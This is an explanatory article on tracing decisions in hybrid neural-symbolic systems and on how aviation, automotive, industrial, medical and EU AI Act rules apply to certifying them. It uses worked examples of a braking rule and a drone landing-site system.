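# Testing and certifying hybrid neural-symbolic decision systems in safety-critical applications

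## What a hybrid neural-symbolic system is and where its decisions become hard to trace

A hybrid neural-symbolic system, or neuro-symbolic system, makes decisions using at least one trained neural network and at least one component that follows explicit rules. Engineers propose such systems for cars, aircraft, medicine and industrial plants, where an error can kill, partly because a person can read and check the rules. Even with readable rules, the system's decisions can be hard to trace, and much of the difficulty arises where the neural and rule-based components connect.

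The neural component learns from examples. It takes raw input, such as the pixels of a camera image or the words of a report, and uses a large number of numerical weights to compute an output, usually a set of scores. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores agree with known answers, so the network can recognise a cyclist in the rain even though no line of code describes a cyclist. The symbolic component works on named, discrete facts, such as `pedestrian` is true or `red_light` is false, in steps that an engineer can follow on paper. It may be a list of if-then rules, a formula in logic, a planner that searches for a sequence of actions, or a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints.

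A concept is a named fact that the network passes to the rules. Its grounding is the link between its name and the things in the world that make the network output it.

A small example from the research literature has all of these parts. A car carries a camera and a network that reports whether there is a pedestrian on the road and whether the traffic light is red. One rule turns the report into an action:

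pedestrian ∨ red_light ⇒ stop

where ∨ stands for "or". *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) set the example out in this form. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use it again with a simplified driving dataset, in which each input is a dashcam image and the answer is whether the car may proceed. The chain of steps from image through concepts and rule to brake is the decision path.

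### Four ways of joining the parts

Researchers classify hybrid systems in several competing ways. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, compared the computer scientist Henry Kautz's six types with a three-type scheme. They found Kautz's types hard to apply, with names that are sometimes impossible to tell apart when spoken. The three-type scheme sorts systems by whether learning serves reasoning, reasoning serves learning, or each serves the other. A safety device can therefore change category merely because an engineer lets it send feedback to the network. Testers care more about what passes between the network and the rules, and four arrangements cover most of the systems they meet.

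In the simplest arrangement, as in the car, a neural network identifies concepts and a rule engine makes the decision. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that chooses landing sites for drones. A network labels each patch of the camera image as, for example, grass, water, person or roof. Ordinary geometry code groups the patches into regions and works out which regions lie near or inside others. The result is a graph of weighted facts, such as `grass(x)` and `near_to(x,y)`. The decision layer, which contains no neural network, uses a fixed rule program to infer how safe each region is. A region counts as safe if its score passes a threshold set for the mission and it receives no hazard verdicts over several consecutive frames.

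Full-size driving software is structured similarly. *Moving Forward* (2024) describes how neural networks detect obstacles and traffic lights in Apollo, Baidu's driving stack. According to *SafePlanner* (2026), the planner then selects one of 14 predefined scenes, such as an unprotected right turn at a traffic light.

A network may instead choose the action, which the rules then check. Renkhoff and colleagues describe a well-known version, the shield. Engineers write a safety requirement in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and an algorithm turns it into a filter that lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. The same filter can also be placed before the network to remove unsafe options before the network chooses. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to engineering and operations software and extends it to a digital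 twin, or simulation, of a small nuclear reactor. Learned models propose and rank actions, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before it is executed, and a validated physics model confirms the action and makes the decision.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes wrapping an entire learned pipeline like this. A runtime monitor checks stated conditions while the system operates. If it detects a violation, a simple, verified fallback controller takes over and might only brake. A shield that forbids driving at pedestrians still depends on detecting them, and in a car that detection usually comes from a neural network too.

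Engineers can also build rules into training. One driving-scene requirement in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) is that a traffic light cannot be red, amber and green together. To train a network on the rule "never red and green", an engineer can add a penalty, such as the product of the two scores. If the network gives red 0.9 and green 0.8, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is added to its ordinary error. Training then pushes the penalty down.

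*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate form of this. It turns a written description of a scene, such as traffic, into a temporal-logic formula, measures how badly the network's account of a video fits the formula, and trains the network to reduce the mismatch. It reports better results than existing methods on three video datasets, but describes them as early. After such training, the rule exists only as a tendency in the network's weights. The penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't exclude them, and a network that never reports any light satisfies the colour rule perfectly. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a stricter variant, a layer that gives forbidden combinations of outputs zero probability. This stops the network from reporting a light as both red and green, but not from reporting a red light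 as green.

In the remaining arrangement, a language model writes the input for a solver or planner. In TARGET, a test generator for automated driving that Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe, a language model rewrites a traffic regulation in a small formal language. Software checks the result against the definition of that language, and a symbolic route search then turns it into a simulated road scenario. TARGET produces tests rather than driving decisions, but NeuroSymLand divides the work similarly. OpenAI's o3 model drafted its landing rules on the ground, experts revised them, and no language model runs in flight. The typical error in this arrangement is a formula that is well formed but misstates its source. For example, "Stop if there is a pedestrian *and* a red light" would pass any grammar check even if the regulation says "or".

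### One decision, from camera to brake

Suppose the car reaches its junction at dusk. A pedestrian is stepping out from behind a parked van, and low sun washes out a red signal. The network gives `pedestrian` a score of 0.30 and `red_light` a score of 0.40. The software treats a concept as true if its score is at least 0.5 and false otherwise, so both are false, the rule does not fire, and the car drives on. The rule only states when to stop, and the car goes in all other cases because of a second, unwritten rule. The rule engine has worked correctly. An investigator trying to find out why the car did not stop can lose track of the cause at any of four points.

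One place where decisions become hard to trace is inside the network. The 0.30 results from many multiplications, none of which stands for "half hidden" or "bad light". Methods exist for proving properties of networks, but Chiatti and colleagues write that the guarantees often rest on simplified assumptions or procedures that take a lot of computation.

Decisions remain hard to trace even when the model writes out its reasons. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) includes a sample answer that lists, before the driving plan, a red light at 11.6 metres, a required gap of 12.9 metres and a deceleration of 0.28 metres per second squared. Such a list would be useful to an investigator, but it is a faithful explanation only if it states what actually produced the plan, rather than reasons that merely sound plausible. An investigator cannot determine this from the list alone.

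The conversion to concepts turns the 0.30 into "false". The rule then receives the same input for a pedestrian whom the network half detected as for an empty road with a score of 0.01. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues single out this boundary, noting that if a pedestrian is missing from the symbolic description of the scene, the reasoning that follows may be formally correct but based on a scene that does not match the real one. A concept may also have the right name but the wrong meaning. This happens in a reasoning shortcut, where the system learns a wrong grounding that still yields correct final decisions on the training data.

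Rules can catch some of these errors. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) uses a logic program to compare the reported colour of a light with what nearby vehicles are doing, since cars in a lane with a red light should be stopped. The results are preliminary and come from one simulated town, and the method is of little use when no other vehicles are at the junction.

A more general remedy is an interface contract, a written statement of what one component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want such contracts to cover uncertainty and allow "unknown" as an answer. Under such a contract, the car's rule would have received "unknown" instead of "false", and someone would have had to decide beforehand what the car should do in that case.

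The rules themselves become hard to follow when there are too many of them. A reviewer can write out all eight combinations of three yes-or-no concepts, but thirty concepts have more than a billion combinations. Renkhoff and colleagues point out that for propositional logic, where every statement is either true or false, a procedure to check an argument always exists but can become very slow. For first-order logic, which describes objects and their relations, no general procedure exists, although tools succeed in many individual cases. NeuroSymLand's vocabulary has 19 object classes, seven attributes and ten relations. Twenty regions in an image form 380 ordered pairs, so the relations alone allow 3,800 possible facts. The experts who reviewed the draft rules had to watch for rules that interacted in unintended ways.

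The order in which software applies its rules also matters. Apollo selects its scene again in every control cycle, so explaining a single turn may involve tracing a long series of selections. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) reports that Apollo considers traffic regulations before it picks a scene, while Autoware, another open driving stack, enforces them within its lane-driving planner. The two systems therefore apply the same regulation at different points in the decision path.

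Learned rules also pose a difficulty: anyone can read them, but no person chose them, so there is nobody to ask which exceptions they should have had. Chiatti and colleagues describe a program, AnyBURL, that extracts such rules from a biomedical database, for example that a drug which targets a gene associated with a symptom is likely to treat that symptom.

The last place is the combination of uncertain outputs. Suppose the car's engineers keep the scores and apply the rule to them directly, without first turning them into true and false. If the two concepts are independent, the probability that at least one of them holds is

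1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.58,

which is above 0.5, so the car stops. The network, the rule and the threshold are all unchanged and the action is the opposite one. Independence is itself a guess. If the two conditions overlap as far as they can, the probability is 0.40 and the car goes; if they never occur together, it is 0.70. An investigator who knows the scores and the rule still cannot reconstruct the decision without knowing how the software combined them.

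NeuroSymLand combines its strongest weighted proofs into a score and keeps a useful trace of the facts and rules behind each proof. Qian and colleagues also tested a version that used deterministic logic instead of probabilistic rules. It chose a safe touchdown point in 58 simulated scenarios, compared with 61 for the original. The totals are close, but they don't measure how many individual verdicts changed.

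### The vocabulary of assurance

Verification means showing, by proof, test or review, that a system meets its stated requirements. For the car, a verifier might show that the brake command follows within a tenth of a second whenever either concept is true. Validation means showing that the stated requirements are right for the system's actual use. The one-rule car fails validation because it has no requirement about cyclists.

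Renkhoff and colleagues compare verification to validity in logic, and validation to soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. "All dogs are birds" follows validly from "all animals are birds" and "all dogs are animals", but the argument is unsound because the first premise is false. The car's decision at dusk also followed validly from its premises, one of which was false.

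Both activities refer to an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to operate, such as dry city streets in daylight below 50 kilometres an hour. There may be no evidence about how a car verified for daylight performs at dusk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is the formal acceptance by an authority or accredited body that the system meets the applicable safety rules.

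After an accident, investigators reconstruct a decision from the decision record, which is the data the system stored during operation. If the car's record holds only `pedestrian = false` and not the score of 0.30, they cannot tell whether the network registered nothing or came close to reporting a person.

### Does the symbolic half make assurance easier?

There are reasonable grounds for optimism, because rules have a stated meaning and verifiers can check them with methods long used on ordinary software. *NeuroStrata* argues that if a vehicle's high-level decisions are deterministic programs, engineers can apply decades of work on formal verification to them, while testing and monitoring cover the learned parts underneath. The 2026 agenda of Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues adds the economic argument that engineers may not need to verify the entire system again if they can show that a new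 version of a network satisfies the old interface contract.

In 2024, Renkhoff and colleagues could find no earlier survey on testing hybrid systems. They saw "great potential" in using symbolic parts to check neural ones, but their findings on individual systems were less optimistic. For DeepProbLog, which feeds a network's readings into a logic program, they identified proof procedures for testing the logic and generated images for testing the network. For the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero, in which a network guides a search through possible moves, they found no applicable test framework. They concluded that existing methods were partly sufficient for testing the neural and symbolic parts separately, and that hybrid systems needed their own testing frameworks.

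Two years later, researchers in the field describe much the same gap. In November 2025, 23 of them met for Dagstuhl Seminar 25452, a week-long workshop in Germany on practical applications. In their report, *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, the organisers Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen call integration at scale for real-world use "an open challenge" and criticise the field's reliance on synthetic problems such as adding handwritten digits.

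The seminar also produced the article on the RAIL principles, which are reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Chiatti and colleagues treat each principle as a scale on which a designer can place a system. The assurances scale runs from networks trained without any requirements, which need external validation, to networks whose architecture guarantees the requirements are met. Systems in between penalize rule violations during training or check the network after training.

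They write that companies already surround networks with hand-written code that enforces rules, and that the products work, but that assurances "remain the most challenging" of the four principles for such software. The seminar manuscript states that for these modular systems "no guarantees exist on system behaviour". It also offered the principles as a new evaluation standard for AI, but the August 2026 version drops that claim and acknowledges that the treatment is only qualitative and that metrics are still to come.

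Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, an undated project page, says the field's claims about verifiability and safety lack "convincing, scaled examples". Even Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, who argue for the approach, write about moving it beyond "isolated demonstrations".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the hopeful one is well founded for the rules and, with more work, for the interfaces, while the sceptical one concerns the complete system in real conditions, where there is little published evidence. NeuroSymLand is one of the better-measured examples, but its safety results all come from simulation; the 100 trials with real computing hardware measured speed, memory and power. It chose a safe landing site in 61 of 72 scenarios, more than any rival, and an unsafe one in the other 11. One rival, SegOpticalFlow, proposed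 a site in only 63 scenarios, of which 53 were safe and 10 unsafe. Which system is safer depends on whether a drone that finds no landing site can safely stay in the air.

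## Finding out what the certification rules require

The established rules for safety-critical software work for the symbolic half of a hybrid system but not for the neural half. Regulators and standards bodies have been writing rules for trained networks for several years, but have only recently started writing them for networks combined with symbolic reasoning. At the end of 2026, anyone seeking approval for a hybrid system therefore has to work from a mixture of law, voluntary standards and drafts, and the mixture differs between aircraft, cars and medical devices.

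### Tracing requirements to code

Three standards are the main models for conventional software. Aviation authorities accept DO-178C (2011) as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) adapts the more general IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. All three grade software by the harm its failure could cause and require more work for higher grades. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects.

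Traceability is a central requirement of all three standards. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they must link each piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements exposes code that no requirement calls for, which may do something nobody has considered. The standards also require structural coverage, which means that the tests must exercise the code and developers must measure how much of it ran.

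The rule engine in the one-rule car can meet both demands, since one line of code implements its one requirement. At its highest grade, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means that the tests must show each condition changing the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 highly recommend the same at their highest grades. Three tests are enough for the car:

| `pedestrian` | `red_light` | Action |
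|---|---|---|
| false | false | go |
| true | false | stop |
| false | true | stop |

Changing either `pedestrian` or `red_light` alone turns "go" into "stop". A single rule with *n* independent conditions usually needs *n* + 1 tests, so a rule that joined thirty concepts with "or" would need 31 tests instead of about a billion. These tests cover one rule at a time and do not show how several rules interact.

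The backward trace also reveals two design choices that no requirement mentions: the unwritten rule that the car proceeds whenever the stop rule does not fire, and the threshold of 0.5. Under DO-178C, such choices are derived requirements, and developers must pass each one to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Those people would then have to decide whether a pedestrian with a score of 0.30 should count as absent. Applying the old standard is a rather good way to expose this question, but the standard contains no guidance on how to answer it.

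The network's requirement, to report `pedestrian` whenever there is a pedestrian on the road, looks just as simple. Under DO-178C, the developers would refine it until a programmer could write the code without further information. Nobody knows how to do that for "pedestrian", which is why the engineers trained a network. They can link the requirement to the network as a whole, but not to any particular weight, and they can't link any weight back to a requirement.

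Coverage has the opposite problem, because the network passes too easily. The program that runs it is a short loop that multiplies, adds and, in many designs, replaces negative sums with zero. One photograph of an empty wall will normally produce both positive and negative sums, which exercises every line and every branch. The coverage tool then reports 100% before the network has received an image of a pedestrian. Testing every possible input isn't feasible, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256^10,000 versions, a number with about 24,000 digits.

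Readable rules can also fail the backward trace. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how many flights a jet engine has left before it fails. The system has no neural network, only a tree of 411 fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be true to a degree. One rule concludes that if one sensor reading is high, another low and a third medium, the efficiency value for the high-pressure compressor is −0.00186. A reviewer can read that rule and a tester can exercise it, but a fitting procedure chose the number. The engineers fixed the conclusions of 99 rules by design, for example that an engine whose low-pressure shaft counts as failed has no life left. The conclusions of the other 312 came from data.

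The important distinction for a certifier is therefore between behaviour that somebody specified and behaviour that a procedure learned from examples. In a hybrid system, the symbolic components are often specified and the neural components learned, but an applicant who assumes this is always true will misclassify symbolic rules that were learned.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether aircraft and their equipment may fly in the EU. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that developers may struggle to fully describe a learned system's behaviour through "flow-down of requirements", the stepwise refinement that DO-178C relies on. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, calls the requirement-driven framework "unsuitable" for certifying such systems.

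EASA first asks how much authority the AI has. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) set the agency's programme, which distinguishes four levels, numbered 0 to 3. A blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the sub-levels in the agency's newest guidance. NeuroSymLand, the landing-site system for drones, could fall under almost any of them, depending on what its operator lets it do:

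| Level | Role of the AI | How a landing-site system might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Stores terrain labels for a later survey |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Highlights people and roofs on the remote pilot's screen |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests three sites, and the pilot picks one |
| 2A | Acts towards the person's goal; the person can override it | Picks a site and descends unless the pilot cancels |
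| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Exchanges information with the pilot and adjusts the plan |
| 3A | Has full authority; a person steps in when alerted | Lands by itself and alerts the pilot if it finds no site |
| 3B | Has full authority, with no person involved | Lands with nobody supervising |

The drone can move from 1B to 3A without any change to its software. An applicant should therefore decide what role the human will have before collecting evidence, because evidence for a system that makes suggestions will not support certifying one that acts.

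Authority isn't the only factor in the classification. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the requirements also depend on how a failure would affect safety, as they do for classical systems. According to mefby, EASA also proposes to credit AI systems for the accidents they prevent. A board at the agency could lower a system's assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

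#### Which documents cover a hybrid system

EASA has treated hybrid AI as a category since its 2023 roadmap. The roadmap defines logic- and knowledge-based AI, also called symbolic AI, as an approach that solves problems "by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base". It defines hybrid AI as any mixture of this approach with machine learning or statistical methods, and gives neuro-symbolic reasoning as an example. The agency widened its scope partly because aviation's safety standards were leading some applicants towards knowledge-based methods, although most used machine learning.

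The formal rules do not yet reflect that definition. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment that proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers only supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns without labels. EASA intends to add knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI later, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

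The proposal's narrow scope comes from its source. The terms of reference for the rulemaking task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, build on Issue 02 of the agency's AI Concept Paper, from March 2024. In that paper, EASA included hybrid AI and large language models in its long-term plans but applied the guidance only to machine learning.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It is the first version to cover symbolic AI, and it also adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Manufacturers can use the paper to see what the agency is likely to require, but it is not law.

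Comments on the November proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency had not published its responses by 10 September. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, that will connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

The November proposal covers the landing drone's network but not its probabilistic rules. If the drone lands without a person overseeing each decision, it is a Level 3 system, which the proposal also leaves out. Proposed Issue 03 covers both probabilistic rules and Level 3, but it is only guidance under consultation.

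An applicant can start certification before the rules are final. The roadmap mentions that EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements the agency writes for a design that existing rules don't cover. Issue 02 names another route, the Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency records a certification question for a particular project. On both routes the applicant negotiates the requirements case by case, so early talks with the agency matter more than they do for conventional software.

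#### What Proposed Issue 03 would demand

The 239-page document first distinguishes traditional programs from knowledge-based AI, and this distinction determines which rules apply to the symbolic component. According to mefby's account of the opening chapters, EASA does not count a traditional program as knowledge-based AI if people wrote every rule into the code and can trace each one. A knowledge-based system has a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences from a store of facts and rules.

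On this reading, the car's single rule would be ordinary software, and conventional methods would be enough. NeuroSymLand's rule program, which derives and scores conclusions from thousands of possible facts, looks much more like knowledge-based AI. Many systems will fall between the two. A planner with a fixed list of hand-written scenes is close to ordinary software, but one that searches for new sequences of actions is not. An applicant with a borderline component has a good reason to keep it simple, because they can then use methods that certifiers have accepted for decades.

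EASA proposes learning assurance for learned components and a parallel process, logic- and knowledge-based (LKB) assurance, for knowledge-based ones. Both shift much of the evidence from the code to the data or knowledge that shapes the system's behaviour. The developers of a network have to show that its training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the network also works in situations outside those data. The developers of a knowledge-based component do the same kind of work on the knowledge base. For example, the car's rules are incomplete if they don't cover cyclists, even if the rule engine executes them correctly.

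Conventional development follows a V, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up. EASA's process joins two Vs into a W, one for the data, scenarios and knowledge that shape the model and one for its implementation. It produces an "AI constituent", which may contain several components but which engineers can treat from outside as an ordinary part of the aircraft.

Since nobody can trace a network's behaviour to individual requirements, EASA instead uses the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the system as a whole, and the more detailed operational design domain of the AI constituent. An applicant shows that an output occurred within conditions the system was built to handle, rather than that it came from a particular rule. According to mefby, the agency accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, and aims to bound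 and manage the uncertainty.

This substitute is weaker than what it replaces, as the example of the car at dusk shows. If the car's operational design domain includes only daylight, the failure is easy to classify because the car was operating outside its limits and something should have detected that. If the domain includes dusk, the car produced the wrong output within its declared limits, and the domain description doesn't explain why.

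Neither kind of assurance by itself addresses mismatches between the components of a hybrid system. A network can satisfy learning assurance with a high rate of correct labels, and a knowledge base can pass every check for correctness and completeness, while the two attach different meanings to `near` or `pedestrian`. mefby describes how EASA would assure learned and knowledge-based components and notes that developers can combine them, but mentions no separate process for the boundary between them. Applicants should expect to write requirements for that boundary themselves, and an interface contract is the natural place for them.

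Under the proposal, operational explainability gives the user the right amount of information at the right moment, while development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a much deeper technical view. A remote pilot may need only the message "no safe site: people near both clearings", whereas an investigator wants the scores, facts and rules behind it. NeuroSymLand's trace of facts and rules would meet most of the pilot's needs but only some of the investigator's, because it starts from the network's labels and does not explain how the network produced them.

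The draft proposes two forms of oversight for Level 3, where no operator watches each decision. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the decisions. A symbolic monitor would hardly count as independent if it took its facts from the same neural network as the decision system.

A language model that drafts a system's rules is a development tool and never flies, but it may still need qualification, which is formal evidence that a tool can be trusted for its task. In its conference paper, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on outputs that have not been checked this way, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Whether the expert review of NeuroSymLand's draft rules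 counts as full verification depends on whether the experts checked each rule against an independent requirement or only looked for mistakes in the draft. An applicant planning to use a language model this way should write down the requirements before the model drafts the rules.

#### Objectives without agreed methods

EASA's guidance sets objectives for developers but gives much less detail on how to meet them. Werner (2026) observes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting the objectives tied to concepts such as the operational design domain. Two applicants could therefore produce quite different evidence for the same objective, and neither could be sure in advance that EASA would accept theirs.

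The European body EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are jointly writing an industry standard, named ED-324 and ARP6983, that is meant to supply some of the missing detail. In Issue 02, EASA lists their work among the sources it expects to use to complete its accepted methods. Publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to slides by ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. That is about five years after the two bodies published a statement of concerns about AI in aviation, in 2021.

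Applicants who also want to sell in the United States face a second set of expectations, from the Federal Aviation Administration. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in operation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe the American and European policies as complementary but currently different.

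The requirements are less demanding for maintenance software. Airlines can get credit for health-monitoring software in their maintenance programmes, but Henry and colleagues explain that this credit covers only tasks that do not affect safety. The expectations they list for such software are a defined operational domain, detection of inputs outside it, a known region of weaker performance, and explanations that maintenance staff can use.

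Their engine tree provides an example of such a region. When they trained it without isolated fan faults and then tested it on those faults, its typical error rose to 19.59 flights, compared with an average of 12.20 over all fault types. It erred on the dangerous side, predicting more life than the engine had. The tree's damage value for the fan stopped rising partway while the engine continued to wear out, so an engineer could see where the reading failed. They had also tried all 286 combinations of three sensors, and none measured the fan's condition well enough by their criteria. An applicant could include that limit in the description of the operational domain. However, all of the data came from a simulation in which every engine eventually fails, and Henry and colleagues do not claim that the tree is ready for certification.

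### Cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error. No such malfunction occurred when the car failed to stop for the pedestrian at dusk.

ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this kind of event, in which a hazard arises because a function isn't good enough for the situation, even though nothing is broken. It distinguishes two causes. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what a component can do, such as the network's weakness in low sun. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for, such as the missing rule about cyclists. In a hybrid system, the neural component will often produce failures of the first kind and the symbolic component failures of the second, so the standard fits these systems despite its age and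 general wording.

An engineer using ISO 21448 looks for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that turn such a weakness into a hazard. For the car, these would include low sun behind a traffic light and a pedestrian half hidden by a van. The engineer estimates the risk, changes the design or restricts the operational design domain, and tests again. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The aim is to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, and to search for unknown ones until there is good reason to think that few remain. The standard doesn't require a trace through the network or an explanation of any single decision, although it is difficult for engineers to correct a weakness they can't locate.

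ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both car standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. This one sets out a life cycle in which developers derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, and then derive requirements for the datasets. Developers therefore trace requirements to data as well as to code. For example, a requirement to stop for pedestrians at dusk leads to a requirement for enough correctly labelled images of pedestrians at dusk, including some with people behind parked vans. An auditor can count those images, but no one can check the AI's weights against a requirement in this way.

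Most of the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 is about machine learning, so developers of a car with a hybrid decision system would still use ISO 26262 for the hand-written rules. As in aviation, they would have to work out for themselves what to require at the interface between the network and the rules. It is useful to start with an interface error, such as `pedestrian` being wrongly false for half a second, and work out what the rule would do and whether the car could still stop in time. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about seven metres in that half second. The developers can then base the network's requirements on what the vehicle can tolerate, for example by limiting how many frames in a row the network may miss a pedestrian. An overall accuracy figure doesn't measure consecutive misses.

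UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, applies to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires the developer to present a safety case, lists many topics that the case must cover, including machine learning, and requires independent assessment. It does not prescribe a particular technology or set a pass mark for road tests. Because any architecture can have a safety case, UL 4600 is the easiest of these standards to apply to a hybrid system, but it also leaves the most room for a poor argument.

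None of the four documents is a law. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves an ordinary car before sale. In the EU, an approval authority examines the vehicle before sale. For fully automated driving systems, Regulation 2022/1426 requires the authority to assess the manufacturer's safety documentation and audit its safety management. A manufacturer can use the ISO standards to support its documents, but following them does not guarantee approval.

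The rules are less developed for factories, power plants and other users of IEC 61508. The 2010 edition mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more helpful because it sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot meet them fully, but engineers can identify other methods that give enough assurance. For Class III, no such methods are known.

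A hybrid system can contain components of different classes. The car's rule belongs in Class I, and its network in Class II at best. That could justify treating each component differently, as long as the rule's classification isn't taken to cover the facts it receives. Another standard on the subject, ISO 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA's slides. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

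### Medical devices

A network that is never changed after approval soon becomes outdated as hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations shift, and developers collect better training images. Under ordinary US rules, a manufacturer may need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new submission, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known weaknesses in place.

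In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

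The wording of the plan matters a great deal for a hybrid device. In software that examines chest scans, for example, a rule might recommend a follow-up scan whenever a network reports `nodule`, a small growth that may be cancer. The plan might allow retraining if the network still finds at least 90% of nodules and clears at least 85% of scans without nodules. If the approved version finds 90% and clears 90%, a retrained version that finds 94% and clears 86% passes.

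Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a nodule. The approved network reports 45 of them and also flags 95 healthy patients, so the rule recommends 140 follow-up scans. The retrained network reports 47 and flags 133 healthy patients, so the rule recommends 180. Two more patients get a correct warning, and 38 more healthy people get an unnecessary scan. If the protocol tested only the network, nobody assessed whether this is a good exchange. The plan should set limits on the final recommendation as well as on the concept.

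Changes to the rule need the same care, even though they look harmless in a text file. If the manufacturer restricts `nodule` to growths above six millimetres, every rule that uses the word changes meaning, even if its text stays the same. In its guidance, the FDA expects manufacturers to consider how planned modifications affect one another and their combined effects. For a hybrid device, this should include changes to what a concept means.

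US law also says that some software that advises doctors is not a medical device, and so doesn't need FDA review, if the doctor can independently examine the basis of each recommendation. Readable rules seem to satisfy that condition, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals. The chest-scan software is therefore a device no matter how clear its explanations are. A rule-based adviser that works only from a doctor's written findings might qualify for the exemption, but would lose it if the developers added a network to read the scans.

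### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies across industries. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs. Its explanatory text includes logic- and knowledge-based methods but excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. EASA makes much the same distinction. The car's rule engine would not be an AI system by itself, but the complete decision system is one because it contains the network. Having a hand-written rule make the final decision does not take the system outside the Act's scope.

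The strictest duties that concern hybrid systems apply to high-risk AI. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can count as high-risk in two main ways. The first is that its use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which includes safety components in critical infrastructure. The second is that it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an independent assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I.

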